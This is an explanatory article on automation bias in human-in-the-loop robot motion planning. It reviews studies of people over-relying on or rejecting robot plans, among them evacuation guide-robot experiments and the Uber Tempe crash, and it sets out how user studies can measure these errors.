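# Automation bias in human-in-the-loop and explainable robot motion planning, and how user studies measure it

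## Robot motion planning, human oversight and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own checking and judgement. Much of the early research on it concerned aircraft cockpits. It matters for robotics because many robots now plan their own movements while a person approves, corrects, steers, monitors or follows the plan, which is called human-in-the-loop planning. Part of the person's job is to catch bad plans, which they cannot do reliably if they accept plans mainly because the robot proposed them. Rejecting good plans is also a failure, because it loses the benefit of the planner. User studies try to detect both failures by showing participants a mix of right and wrong plans and recording how they respond. Some also test whether explaining the robot's motion helps participants tell right plans from wrong ones.

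### The motion planning problem

A motion planner is an algorithm that finds a path or trajectory from a start to a goal at low cost while satisfying constraints such as avoiding collisions. Brandão, Canal and colleagues, in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, give a formal version that covers both robots crossing a floor and arms reaching for an object. A configuration *q* describes the robot at one moment, for instance by the angles of its joints or by its position and heading. A trajectory ξ assigns a configuration to every moment, beginning at a start configuration and ending somewhere in a set of acceptable goals. A cost function C turns each trajectory into a number, such as its length or the energy it uses. Constraints H₁, H₂ and so on express what the robot must respect, and each takes the form Hᵢ[ξ] ≤ 0, so that a positive value means a violation (a collision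 constraint might measure how far the robot's body overlaps a wall). The planner then has to solve:

minimise C[ξ] subject to Hᵢ[ξ] ≤ 0 for every *i*

Planners search for ξ in different ways, and each type fails differently. Search-based planners such as A\* typically divide the space into discrete states and explore the most promising ones first, ranking them by the cost so far plus a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost. If the heuristic overestimates, the search can settle on a higher-cost route than necessary. Sampling-based planners such as RRT\* connect randomly drawn configurations into a growing tree and keep improving the best path until time runs out, so a short time limit can leave a detour or no path at all. Optimisation-based planners such as Trajopt start from a complete but rough trajectory and adjust it step by step to lower the cost and remove constraint violations. They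 tend to find the best solution near the starting trajectory, and that solution may be poor. In one simulation by Brandão and colleagues, Trajopt failed when it started from a straight line between an arm's position above a table and a target below it, but succeeded from a different starting trajectory. Any planner will also fail when no trajectory satisfies all the constraints.

All of these faults except the last lie in the search for a solution. A plan can also be bad because the problem given to the planner was wrong, as in the example used from here on. A delivery robot in a hospital proposes a 60-metre route to a ward through corridor A, which a nurse has to approve before the robot sets off. The nurse knows that corridor A is closed, so the right route is the 75-metre one through corridor B. With length as the cost, C is 60 for A and 75 for B, so the planner has correctly picked the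 shorter route for the problem it was given. That problem lacks a constraint because nobody has entered the closure in the robot's map. More computing time would not help, because the planner needs the information that the nurse has.

But people who disagree with a planner can be wrong. Brandão and colleagues describe two reasons a person might expect a different trajectory from the one the planner returns. The person may misunderstand the problem, for example by believing that the robot fits through a passage that is too narrow for it, or the planner may have missed a better trajectory that the person can see. A nurse who insisted on corridor B out of habit, on a day when A was open and clear, would add 15 metres to every trip without any benefit. Any measure of how well people oversee a planner therefore needs an independent record of which plans were right.

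### Automation bias and complacency

The aviation industry and its regulators automated flight systems largely to reduce human error. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied how automation can also cause errors when people treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They had pilots of "glass" cockpits, which use electronic displays, fly scenarios in which they could make such errors. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the joint work with Mosier, separates two kinds. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation. For example, the nurse approves corridor A because the robot proposed it, despite knowing about the closure. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the nurse is monitoring a robot on its way when a bed blocks the corridor ahead, and does nothing because no alarm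 sounds.

One of Skitka's experiments indicates how large both effects can be. Eighty students did a simplified flight task, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed action and gave a wrong directive for another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

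Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid did not flag, while students without it missed 0.18. Both groups faced the same events on the same displays, so the difference is good evidence that the aid made people less watchful. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. Students who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

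Yet the aided group gave more correct responses over the whole session, 88.67 against 83.68, because the aid was right on most events and its help there outweighed the harm it did on the few it got wrong. A competent motion planner is likely to produce the same pattern, so average performance is a poor guide to automation bias. A hospital could record faster deliveries and fewer mistakes overall even if its nurses approved most of the bad routes.

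Adding a second person did not reduce omission or commission errors in Skitka's study of 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and 96 in pairs. Telling participants that they must verify the aid's directives did not help either, nor did printing the word "Verify" beside each one. Participants who were taught about the two kinds of error made fewer commission errors (2.59 out of six, against 3.84 after ordinary training), but they missed just as many unannounced events. These were students on a simplified task, and trained staff may behave differently, but the results count against assuming that a human check works because someone has been told to perform it.

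Complacency, a concept related to automation bias, means monitoring an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Reliability is essential to the definition because it is sensible to check a robot that fails once in a thousand trips less often than one that fails once in ten. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) note that researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately, and they review both in terms of attention. They find that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention, as it might for a nurse on a busy ward.

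The term has since spread beyond aviation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define automation bias as the tendency of technology users to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. The report deals with general-purpose AI, so its evidence on robots is indirect, but approving a planned route is similar in that accepting the plan takes one tap, while rejecting it may mean drawing another.

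### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, distinguish trust from reliance. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting the robot's plan, following it, or not interrupting it. The nurse who approves corridor A therefore relies on the robot but does not necessarily trust it. Lee and See connect trust to reliance through a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

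People often rely on a robot more or less than their trust in it would suggest. A nurse may distrust the robot but approve its route anyway because a patient needs help. Another may trust it completely but carry the medicine by hand because that is quicker than using the approval screen. Lee and See explain that people who trust a system may not use it because they lack time or because of the effort of engaging it. They also list workload and self-confidence among the influences on behaviour.

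In Skitka's flight task, the aid gave correct directives 94% of the time, but participants estimated about 82% on average. Although they underestimated its reliability, they still followed most of its wrong directives. A questionnaire on perceived reliability alone would have shown mild scepticism and missed this overreliance.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a robot, or reliance on it, and how often the robot is right. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Either can cause problems. They describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the potential benefit.

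### Right and wrong plans, accepted and rejected

If a plan is simply right or wrong, and the nurse simply accepts or rejects it, four outcomes are possible.

| | Nurse accepts | Nurse rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan is right** (corridor A is open) | Appropriate reliance: the robot takes the 60-metre route | Under-reliance: the robot takes a needless 75-metre route |
| **Plan is wrong** (corridor A is closed) | Over-reliance: the robot heads for a closed corridor | Appropriate rejection: the nurse sends the robot through B |

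Over-reliance is accepting the robot's plan when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Commission errors fall in the lower left cell of the table, as do omission errors if "accepting" includes letting a robot carry on without interruption. Lee and See warn that reliance is often a matter of degree. For example, a nurse might approve the first half of a route or watch the robot closely while it drives. The table leaves out such cases to keep the count clear.

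A study needs to count how many right plans and how many wrong plans participants accept and reject. Suppose a robot proposes 100 routes, of which 90 are right. One nurse rejects exactly the ten wrong ones. Another rejects ten at random, which on average means accepting 81 right routes and nine wrong ones, and rejecting nine right routes and one wrong one. Both nurses' overall acceptance rate is 90%, the same as the robot's accuracy, so both look perfectly calibrated by that measure, even though the second accepts nine of the ten wrong routes on average. A study that uses only wrong plans can't detect when people reject right ones, so a participant who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

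### When a wrong acceptance is not bias

Over-reliance is an outcome, and automation bias is one possible cause of it. Suppose the nurse approves corridor A on a day when it is closed. The nurse may not have been told about the closure, in which case approving the route was reasonable given the available information. The nurse may have known about the closure but been unable to tell which corridor the route ran through, because the screen showed it as a line on an unlabelled floor plan. Or the nurse may have had only five seconds between two patients and no chance to check. The robot heads for the closed corridor in all three cases, but none of them shows that the robot's proposal replaced the nurse's own judgement.

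Even a deliberate decision not to check a robot's plan can be defensible. If the robot is nearly always right and a bad route wastes only a few minutes, checking each plan may take more time than it saves. Not checking is much harder to defend when the robot carries urgent medicine, or when a glance at a notice on the wall would show whether the plan is right.

Skitka asked to what extent automation bias is a bias. The design of the flight task partly answered this, because participants had accurate gauges in front of them and knew that they were accurate. In later scenario studies, the experimenters stated the reliability of both the aid and the other instruments as percentages (99%, 80% or 50%) at each decision. Someone who followed an 80% reliable aid over a 99% reliable gauge had therefore been told both figures. These scenarios also separated people who never looked at the contradicting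 evidence from people who saw it and gave it too little weight.

Commission errors remain harder to attribute to automation than omission errors. Skitka could compare how often people missed events with and without the aid, but could not make the same comparison for wrong directives, because people without an aid receive none. Route planning studies can partly address this problem. An experimenter can ask a second group of nurses, with the same information and time, to choose between corridors A and B before any robot has proposed a route. If many of them also choose A, the robot's proposal cannot be the only reason the first group approved A.

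## How often people follow a robot that is wrong, or refuse one that is right

Much of the evidence on over-reliance in robotics comes from guide robots, because an observer can count who follows them. The best-known experiment is *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Robinette, Li and colleagues. Each of 26 participants followed a robot to a meeting room. The robot performed well for half of them and badly for the rest. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a press release on the study, the faulty robot, which a hidden researcher was steering, led people into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before it reached the right one.

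While each participant sat in the meeting room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway outside and set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which pointed to an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot rather than leaving through the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

The team then tried more obvious failures on 16 more people. For some, the robot stopped on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter said that it had broken down. For others, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of all 42 participants followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Since everyone in the main experiment followed, these figures imply that 11 of the other 16 did too. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*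 (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports that 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed or stood by it, as did all 13 who had not, which is one more person than in Robinette's figures. Only errors during the emergency itself deterred anyone from following the robot.

These rates are very high, but most of them do not measure over-reliance as defined earlier, which requires the robot's plan to be wrong. The back exit was a real exit, and the way to the familiar one led through smoke, so even participants who had forgotten the robot's earlier mistakes could have had a good reason to follow it. The robot's direction was clearly wrong only in the dark-room condition, which few people faced. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports that when a smoke alarm surprised 112 people during another experiment, about 95% followed a robot to a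 distant, less familiar exit. That exit was not necessarily a bad choice either, though the result makes it unlikely that the 2016 figure was high only because of a small sample.

### Lower rates in virtual buildings

People were much more willing to abandon a faulty robot on a screen. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), online participants had to find their way out of two virtual mazes, and chose before each one whether to use a guide robot. In the first maze, the robot went straight to the exit, took a long detour, or stopped in a corner with no exit. It always performed the same way in the second maze, though participants did not know it would.

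One experiment, with 106 participants, offered a $1 bonus that shrank with time. Another, with 129, presented the maze as a building that participants had to leave in an emergency before a timer ran out. The table shows how many participants used the robot in the first maze and then chose it again.

| | After good guidance | After bad guidance |
|---|---|---|
| **Money bonus** | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |
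| **Simulated emergency** | 29 of 30 | 31 of 60 |

Bad guidance made a large difference in the simulated emergency. In the experiment with the bonus, the gap between good and bad robots was small enough to be due to chance. The emergency experiment also used a different-looking robot and different instructions, and the researchers ran the two experiments separately, so we can't conclude that people become more careful when more is at stake.

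Of the 42 people who went back to a bad robot in the bonus experiment, 20 did not report trusting it, and 12 of those 20 said they went back out of curiosity. Some participants thought a poor guide was better than none, although the instructions said that people without a robot typically earned about $0.50 and people with a bad one earned about nothing.

Wagner and colleagues later made the virtual experiment more like the 2016 design by having the robot get lost on the way to a meeting room before an emergency began. Again, far fewer people followed the robot after its mistake. The researchers had therefore expected the same result in a real building, and were surprised to find the opposite. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests an explanation: people who feel in danger may hand over responsibility to the robot. This fits poorly with what participants told Wagner and colleagues, since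 some had seen and smelled the smoke but had not felt in immediate danger.

### Why people follow

Wagner and colleagues asked participants in the real building whether following the robot meant that they trusted it, and 81% agreed. The researchers suspect that people inferred their trust from having just followed the robot. The bonus experiment supports this suspicion, because participants answered separate questions about trust and use, and use without trust was common.

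Another possible explanation, that people knew the fire was staged, is incomplete. Several participants in the real building did dismiss the danger as part of the experiment, and ethical rules prevent researchers from exposing people to real danger. But people followed the robot whether or not they found the scenario realistic. Disbelief would also explain why they weren't careful, but not why they preferred the robot's exit to the one they knew.

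People can think a robot is malfunctioning and still obey it, especially when a researcher has set up the encounter. The researchers suggested that participants may have followed the robot out of politeness or because they thought they had to in order to finish the experiment, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* Wagner and colleagues describe two other experiments with results consistent with this. In one, by Bainbridge and colleagues, people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it did so over video from another room. In the other, by Salem and colleagues (2015), participants carried out a robot's odd request even after it had made errors. Neither request had much to do with the robot's competence.

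People also comply with robots when they do not know that they are in an experiment. Wagner and colleagues describe a study in which a robot waited outside a locked dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Groups let it in about 70% of the time, and about 80% of individuals did when it looked like it was delivering food. Fifteen people identified the robot as a possible bomb threat, and 13 of them let it in anyway. Obedience to an experimenter can't explain this, although ordinary courtesy might. The study concerns granting a robot's request, which is quite different from accepting its plan.

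The 2016 experiment best supports the reading that participants did not consider an alternative. Many told the researchers that they had not noticed the exit sign and had looked almost entirely at the robot. Wagner and colleagues point out that such people may not have decided whether to trust the robot, because they did not realise they had a choice.

People follow a robot less often when they can see another option. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulation in which the robot pointed one way while a group of people ran the other way, and most participants went with the crowd. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports a related virtual experiment in which a robot that led people all the way to the exit persuaded more of them than a series of robots that each pointed to the next.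 Running with a crowd may be no more thoughtful than following a robot, so these results do not show that people used better judgement, but they suggest that a high following rate partly reflects how prominent the robot is. If the nurse's screen shows only the route through corridor A, approval may likewise mean that the nurse never thought of corridor B.

### Advice that people could check

*Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation* (Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2013) used a task in which people could easily tell whether the robot was right, unlike an evacuee in an unfamiliar building. Twelve participants drove a small robot through a maze taped on a tarp, walking beside it, while a tablet on the robot displayed a recommended direction at each junction. The whole maze was in view and simple enough to solve unaided. Each person did four runs. The advice was good in the first and last runs,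 and in between the robot recommended a needlessly long route once and a dead end once.

Participants declined 38 of 514 directions, or about 7%. This figure understates their willingness to disagree, because the robot adjusted its route after every deviation, so one disagreement with a plan counted as one refusal followed by several acceptances. It also combines responses to good and bad advice. More informative is the dead end, where all but one of the participants who reached it right after a good first run followed the robot in.

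More people deviated from the long route than Mason and colleagues had expected. They think this is because the route began by leading away from the goal at the centre of the maze, whereas the route to the dead end began by leading towards it. If so, participants did check the advice, but they used the rule of thumb that a good route heads towards the goal. This rule would mislead the nurse both when the robot wrongly suggests the short route through corridor A, which is closed, and when it rightly suggests the longer route through corridor B.

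Some participants here looked for their own path because they guessed that the researchers had programmed the robot to mislead them. Knowing that they are in an experiment can therefore make people less likely to follow a robot, whereas in the evacuation studies it pushed the following rate up.

In *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025), 176 online participants watched a video in which a family healthcare robot tells its user that it is 4 PM and time for medication, while the user remembers the time as 5 PM. When asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 participants chose the robot's time, 53 chose the remembered time, and ten chose neither. How much the robot explained and how sociable it was made no significant difference to the choice.

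Wang and colleagues call this a tendency towards overtrust, partly because some participants sided with the robot even though they suspected that it had malfunctioned or that someone had changed its settings. But nothing in the story establishes which time is correct, so the study is better evidence about whom people believe in a dispute than about how often they follow bad advice. The memory also belonged to a fictional stranger, and people may defend their own more firmly, particularly when they will be taking the pill themselves.

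*Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles with known right answers. Eighty students first took turns with a robotic dog to search for cubes that carried parts of a code. The dog was either good or bad at finding useful cubes, and either attentive or not. An attentive dog followed the student around and did a "happy dance" when the student found a useful cube. Each student then answered nine visual logic puzzles after seeing the dog's recommended answer. The dog was wrong on five, and the researchers counted how often students chose the same wrong answer. They had warned everyone that the dog was still learning and might make mistakes.

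Students who had worked with an incompetent but attentive dog copied its wrong answers about as often as those who had worked with a competent one, while students whose dog was both incompetent and inattentive copied it less. These rates overstate the dog's influence because its errors came on the harder puzzles, where some students would have picked the same wrong answers without help. Puzzle difficulty can't explain the difference between groups, since everyone solved the same puzzles, but that difference was only just statistically significant and needs to be replicated. If it is replicated, friendly behaviour unrelated to accuracy can cancel out the caution that a robot's mistakes would otherwise produce.

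### After a failure

The opposite mistake, refusing a robot that is right, has received less direct study. In the virtual mazes, 30% of participants in the simulated emergency declined the robot at the start, and many of them wrote that they did not want to put their lives in the hands of a machine. With only a bonus at stake, 15% declined. These people had not yet seen the robot perform, so they were being cautious about an unknown machine, whether or not it would have guided them well. A clearer case is the five of 30 participants in the bonus experiment who gave up a robot that had just led them straight to the exit. Three of them wanted to try the maze themselves.

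Mason and colleagues saw a similar refusal in the arrow maze. One participant recognised the layout from an earlier run and set off at once along the long route the robot had taught them, although this time the robot would have recommended a shorter one. A nurse who insists on corridor B out of habit makes the same kind of error.

Refusal after a failure is harder to judge. In the simulated emergency, half of the people with a bad robot stopped using it, and they were right to, because it was about to fail again. Mason and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Desai and colleagues in which participants took a robot through a slalom course and could switch between letting it drive itself and driving it with some automatic protection. The robot sometimes turned the wrong way by design. According to Robinette and colleagues, operators in such studies typically stopped using the autonomous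 mode when it performed poorly. This is sensible while the faults last but becomes under-reliance if operators keep driving by hand after the robot has recovered.

The timing of a robot's failure affects how much people trust it afterwards. According to Manor and colleagues' summary, Xu and Howard found that robots that did well at the start tended to keep people's trust, while early errors usually led to a lasting decline. Desai and colleagues found that trust fell more sharply when a robot became unreliable after a good start than when it had failed consistently. These findings are compatible. Trust is high by the time of a late failure, so it has further to fall, but people who have already seen the robot work have more reason to expect it to work again than people who saw it fail first.

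The arrow maze results fit this account, though the study had only twelve participants. Every participant began with a good run. Trust ratings dropped during the bad runs, but the changes were not statistically significant. By the end of a final good run, most people trusted the robot more than before. Trust did not fully recover, however, as several participants had given the robot the maximum rating of ten after the first run and nobody did after the last.

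Trust can also return without any improvement in the robot. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks based on construction work, fetching materials and counting bricks. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Trust recovered by 44% in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. Most of the recovery came from questions about how the robot interacted and communicated, and less from questions about its competence. This is partly reassuring, because an apology is no evidence that the robot will succeed next time. But a worker who delegates to the robot again because it apologised is no better calibrated than one who refuses to use it again.

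Nearly all of these studies lasted a single session. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026) instead followed six blind people who each used a suitcase-shaped guide robot in a museum in three separate weeks. When people or objects blocked the way, users could press a button to make the robot ask for room or for help, or deal with the problem themselves. Over the weeks, they increasingly let the robot do the talking in noisy or crowded places but still spoke for themselves in quiet ones.

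Six people are too few to estimate general rates, and delegating a request to move aside is different from accepting a route. Still, the pattern is a reason to be cautious about figures from single-session studies. These users learned where the robot was worth using, rather than just relying on it more or less overall, and newcomers who meet a robot for half an hour have little chance to learn this.

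### Monitoring a self-driving car in Tempe

Long familiarity can also make people less watchful. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in its 2019 report that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against "automation complacency".

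The operator made an omission error, meaning that she did not intervene in a failure that the system had not warned her about. Unlike the participants in the evacuation experiments, she was not asked to follow anything. She relied on the car by not watching the road, so a study that counts only approvals and refusals would have recorded nothing before the impact. A single crash can't show how much of her inattention came from the car's earlier good performance, since people also look at their phones in cars that they drive themselves. The Board did find that the company depended on a human monitor without adequate means of keeping that person attentive.

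## Setting up the task: the person's role and the wrong plans

A study designer must first decide what participants will do, because this determines which of their actions count as relying on the robot. For example, the Uber operator in Tempe relied on the car by looking away from the road, while a nurse relies on a delivery robot by tapping "accept". The designer must then decide which of the robot's plans will be wrong and how participants could find out.

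### Five roles

| Person's role | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | What software can record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving or rejecting a plan | Approving a wrong plan | Rejecting a right plan | Each answer, how long it took, and what the person looked up first |
| Supplying waypoints or corrections | Leaving a faulty path unchanged | Making a good path worse | Every edit, and the path's cost before and after it |
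| Sharing control continuously | Letting the robot steer into a hazard that the person can see | Steering against the robot when its path is good | Joystick movements, the robot's position and its planned path |
| Monitoring with a stop button | Letting a wrong plan run until it is too late to stop it | Stopping the robot during a right plan | Whether and when the person presses the button |
| Following the robot | Staying with it on a wrong route when a better one is available | Leaving it on a right route | The routes that the person and the robot take |

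Approval gives the clearest data because every trial ends with one answer about one plan. However, a nurse who would change only one corner of a route still has to approve or reject the whole route. The designer must also decide what happens if the nurse does not answer. Marquez and Cummings (2008), in *Design and Evaluation of Path Planning Decision Support for Planetary Surface Exploration*, reproduce a ten-level scale of automation that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, so a distracted nurse would leave the robot parked. At level six, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a set time, so the robot would drive off if the nurse were distracted.

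### Waypoints and corrections

Marquez and Cummings had 27 people, mostly graduate students, test a path planner for astronauts walking on the Moon. Participants had to find the path to a goal, through a designated area, with the lowest cost, a score that depended on the angle of the sun because poor light makes lunar terrain hard to read. At the lower level of automation, participants placed every waypoint and the computer only calculated the cost. At the higher level, they placed one waypoint in the designated area and the computer found the lowest-cost path to it and from it to the goal. They could edit the path at both levels.

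| Average result | Lower automation | Higher automation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost above the minimum, simpler cost function | 4.88% | 0.24% |
| Cost above the minimum, harder cost function | 15.53% | 0.25% |
| Time per path | 242 seconds | 162 seconds |
| Correct answers to four questions about the situation | 3.19 | 2.33 |

The questions tested situation awareness, meaning how well people perceive and understand what is going on and can anticipate what comes next. One question asked where the sun was. Marquez and Cummings think awareness fell because participants spent less time on the problem and adjusted fewer paths by hand. They describe the result as automation bias, but their experiment could not show over-reliance on a wrong plan, because the computer always found the optimal path between the points it was given. Participants' lower awareness might have made a wrong plan harder to spot,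 but the experiment did not test this.

All participants used the lower level of automation first, because a pilot study had suggested that starting with the higher level would change how people planned by hand. Some of the drop in awareness could therefore come from tiredness or harder questions in the second half.

Participants rarely edited the computer's paths. Marquez and Cummings suggest that participants probably expected edits to make the paths worse, which was a reasonable belief. In this role, leaving a path unedited is a sign of over-reliance only if an edit would have improved it. Because the person and the planner both shape the final path, its cost alone does not show which of them was responsible for a fault.

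Physical corrections create a different problem, because once someone pushes a robot arm off course, nobody can see where it would have ended up. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, solved this by scripting the arm's movements. Sixty participants watched the arm place coloured shapes into holes over 64 trials and could push it towards the right hole at any time. Since the researchers knew where the arm was heading, they could count both missed corrections and unnecessary ones.

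They programmed the arm to succeed on 75% of trials for half of the participants and on 25% for the other half. They expected people to trust the better robot more and therefore miss more of its failures, but found the opposite. Participants failed to correct 2.8% of the better robot's failures and 11.3% of the worse robot's. They also made unnecessary corrections on 9.8% of the better robot's successes and 2.0% of the worse robot's.

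Wang and colleagues suggest that people held the better robot to a higher standard and gave the worse one the benefit of the doubt. Participants with the worse robot also had 48 failures to correct, compared with 16 for those with the better robot, and may have left some uncorrected to save effort. Tiredness is a less likely explanation, because participants missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second.

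The unnecessary corrections are not clear cases of under-reliance either. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded. Someone who pushed the arm when it was already on course may have been trying to teach it or to protect the bonus.

### Sharing control, monitoring and following

In *Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025), participants wore a virtual reality headset and guided a simulated robot through a forest. The robot could find its own way but could not detect pools of toxic waste, so participants had to keep it away from them. In one condition, they used a joystick to shift the robot's path left or right, and the planner found a new path that favoured that side. In the other, they could take over and drive the robot manually. Two experiments, with 20 participants each, found no significant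 difference between the methods in completion time, workload or exposure to the waste.

The researchers calculated exposure from the distance to the nearest pool at each moment. High exposure could mean that a participant left the robot alone when it needed help, which would be over-reliance. It could also mean that the participant reacted in time but the one-second delay in the controls made the robot turn too late. More detailed records would help separate these cases. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), a study of shared control with 25 participants, recorded the robot's full state, the joystick input and the system's prediction of what the person intended. With these records, an analyst can find the moments when the prediction was wrong and see whether the person resisted. Saving the path that the planner would have taken without any input would also be useful, for the same reason that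 Wang and colleagues needed the arm's script.

Monitoring produces much less data. A nurse who watches a robot on a screen and never presses "stop" may be checking it carefully or may be reading something else. Tracking the nurse's eyes, or pausing the task to ask where the robot is, can help tell which. The designer also has to set a deadline for each wrong plan, after which pressing the button would no longer prevent the harm. A press before the deadline shows that the nurse objected, but not whether the nurse had found the actual fault.

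When people follow a robot, researchers can see where they go but not whether they think they have a choice. In the museum study by Hata and colleagues, the suitcase-shaped robot got stuck several times at a slanted wall, and its blind users had to call for help until actors moved it. Staying beside a stuck robot is not over-reliance if there is no other way to continue. A study of following therefore has to give participants a real alternative and make sure they know about it.

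A change of role can also alter people's opinion of the robot. In *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions* (Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid, 2025), 20 participants sat about a metre behind a line of red tape and worked on a puzzle. A small humanoid robot approached to scan their work. It either asked permission to cross the line or crossed without asking, and it either explained why or did not. Participants reported significantly more trust when it asked, but explanations made no significant difference.

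The researchers had told participants that no robot should cross the line, so a robot that crossed without asking was also breaking a rule. It explained itself only after crossing, which one participant said was too late to be comforting. When a robot asks permission, the participant has an approval task, but Welzel and colleagues analysed questionnaires and interviews rather than participants' answers to the robot. Those answers could not have been right or wrong, since only the participant could say how close was too close.

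### Types of wrong plan

In other studies, the designer can decide in advance what makes a plan wrong. Five types are useful for motion planning:

- An **infeasible** plan is one that the robot cannot carry out, such as a route through a door that is too narrow for it.
- An **unsafe** plan is one that the robot can carry out but that puts someone or something at risk, such as a route across a wet floor.
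- A **needlessly costly** plan works, but a clearly cheaper one is available.
- An **outdated-map** plan suits the robot's map but not the building as it is today, like the route through the closed corridor A.
- A plan that **ignores a preference** is feasible and safe but disregards something that people want, such as quiet outside a ward in the afternoon.

In the planning problem defined earlier, infeasible and unsafe plans violate a constraint Hᵢ, and a needlessly costly plan has a cost C well above the minimum. A plan based on an outdated map uses constraints that no longer match the building, and a plan that ignores a preference comes from a cost function that lacks a term for it. The types can overlap because an outdated map is a cause and the others are effects. For example, the route through corridor A is infeasible because the map is outdated. Recording both is still useful because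 a nurse finds an outdated map by reading today's notices and a narrow door by comparing two widths.

Some plans are only slightly inefficient, while others are much worse than the best one. Marquez and Cummings describe a study by Chen and Pritchett in which some pilots accepted a ready-made emergency flight path without improving it, although a better one existed. If a plan is only 1% longer than the best one, accepting it may be sensible because improving it takes time. A designer should therefore make the inefficiency obvious and tell participants how much it matters.

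The faults should also resemble those that planners produce in practice. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) point out in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* that designers cannot anticipate every situation, so they typically keep a person in the loop. If every wrong plan in a study sends the robot through a wall, the study does not test whether the person in the loop would notice the subtler faults that designers fail to foresee.

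Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested 30 airline pilots with a tool for changing a flight's route. According to Marquez and Cummings, one version let pilots sketch routes, another suggested a route on request, and a third suggested one automatically. Pilots tended to accept the computer's routes even when better ones were available, possibly because they explored fewer alternatives once they had been given a route.

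Warning participants about a fault changes what a study measures. In *Human-Automated Path Planning Optimization and Decision Support*, Cummings, Marquez and Roy gave 34 people a later version of the lunar planner. For the last two trials, the researchers told participants that the planner's cost model was inaccurate and showed them examples of how far off it was. Participants did not have to discover the fault, so these trials measured how well they coped with it.

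With an accurate model, only 2% of the paths that participants submitted were worse than their own first attempt. With an inaccurate model, 18% were worse for one cost function and 35% for another. Participants knew that the numbers were wrong but could not reliably tell whether an edit improved the path.

### Can participants find the error?

Participants need information, independent of the robot, that shows whether the robot's plan is right. Without it, accepting a wrong plan may be the best they can do. The information also has to be easy enough to use that participants who check will usually find the error.

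Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022), in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, tried to meet this requirement in a truck-dispatch task. They recruited 247 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Participants assigned trucks to delivery regions on four maps, aiming to earn as much revenue as possible. On each map, a different computer aid recommended an assignment, which participants could revise. The aids' recommendations were worth 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the highest possible revenue. The researchers designed the faulty recommendations to look plausible, but participants had a list of what each delivery was worth and could take as long as they liked to check.

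Participants performed significantly better with the perfect aid than with any of the others. They trusted it more than the 40% aid, and the aids they ranked highest for trust tended to be more accurate. Frame and colleagues conclude that people noticed when an aid was poor but still stayed too close to its recommendation, an effect known as anchoring.

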